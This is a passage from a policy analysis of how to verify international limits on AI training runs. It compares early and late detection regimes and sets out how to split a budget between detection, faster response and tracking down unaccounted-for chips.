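| 10 | 55 | above 110 | Yes |
| 30 | 65 | above 130 | No |
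| 60 | 80 | above 160 | No |
| 90 | 95 | above 190 | No |

The early regime, which catches half of all runs midway, needs a smaller penalty than the late regime only if the violator keeps a value of less than about 11. With a penalty of 50, the early regime leaves the violator with less than the late regime as long as the value kept is below 60. Above 60, the early regime is worse for the verifier because it needs a larger penalty and leaves the violator with more.

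The violator can influence this number before the verifier finds anything. It can send copies abroad, keep a second cluster ready, or hold the learning rate constant so that training is easy to finish from any checkpoint. A verifier that judges its regime by how often it catches runs midway would miss these preparations.

Real regimes can combine early and late detection. Regime A assumes that the verifier never finds the runs it initially misses, but if chip owners must keep their records, it may find many of them later. Suppose inspectors catch half of all runs midway and another 40% after completion. The expected gain before penalties is still 65, but the violator now pays the penalty 90% of the time, so any penalty above 72 deters it. Keeping old snapshots and rechecking them costs little, and in this example it lowers the necessary penalty below what either regime would need alone.

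### Where to spend the money

The formula can help decide how to divide a limited budget. More reliable detection raises *p*, while earlier detection, faster response and fewer unaccounted chips all lower *r*. Raising *p* is worth more when *r* is low, and lowering *r* is worth more when *p* is high, because being caught deters only if it is likely and has serious consequences.

When inspectors miss many runs and violators lose a lot by being caught, raising the chance of detection is more effective than reducing what a caught violator keeps. In Regime A with a penalty of 50, raising the chance of detection by ten percentage points lowers the violator's expected gain by 12, while reducing what it keeps by ten units lowers that gain by only five. Raising the chance of detection is also the better choice when copies are almost certain to survive, provided governments can agree on a serious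 penalty. Without a penalty, it achieves nothing under Regime B, because the violator would keep its full 100 even if discovery were certain.

Earlier detection makes sense when the verifier already catches most violators but can't punish them much. In Regime B with a penalty of 50, reducing the value a caught violator keeps by ten units lowers the violator's expected gain by nine, while raising the chance of detection from 90% to 95% lowers it by 2.5. However, catching a run at a quarter of its size takes four times as many inspections, and it helps only if the response arrives before the run ends and the violator has few chips in reserve.

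If the response is too slow, governments should speed it up before trying to detect runs earlier. If they need 60 days to respond, finding the reference run on day 90 instead of day 100 prevents no pretraining. Cutting the response to 30 days would stop the run 15 days before pretraining ends, even if it is found on day 100. Preparing the response in advance also costs less than permanently increasing inspections, and it helps when the warning comes from an informant instead of an inspector.

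Tracking down unaccounted-for chips should come first when a violator might have a second cluster. If it has 20,000 spare H100s and a copied checkpoint, moving a halt from day 72 to day 15 adds only 57 days to the time it needs to finish. Reducing its spare chips to 2,000, with the halt still on day 72, adds about 650 days. It also lengthens the breakout time for any violator that might have used those chips, including violators that inspectors haven't found. But if the main danger is a model that can do serious harm on a single server, 2,000 spare chips are as bad as 20,000, and the money is better spent on finding the run before the model reaches that level.
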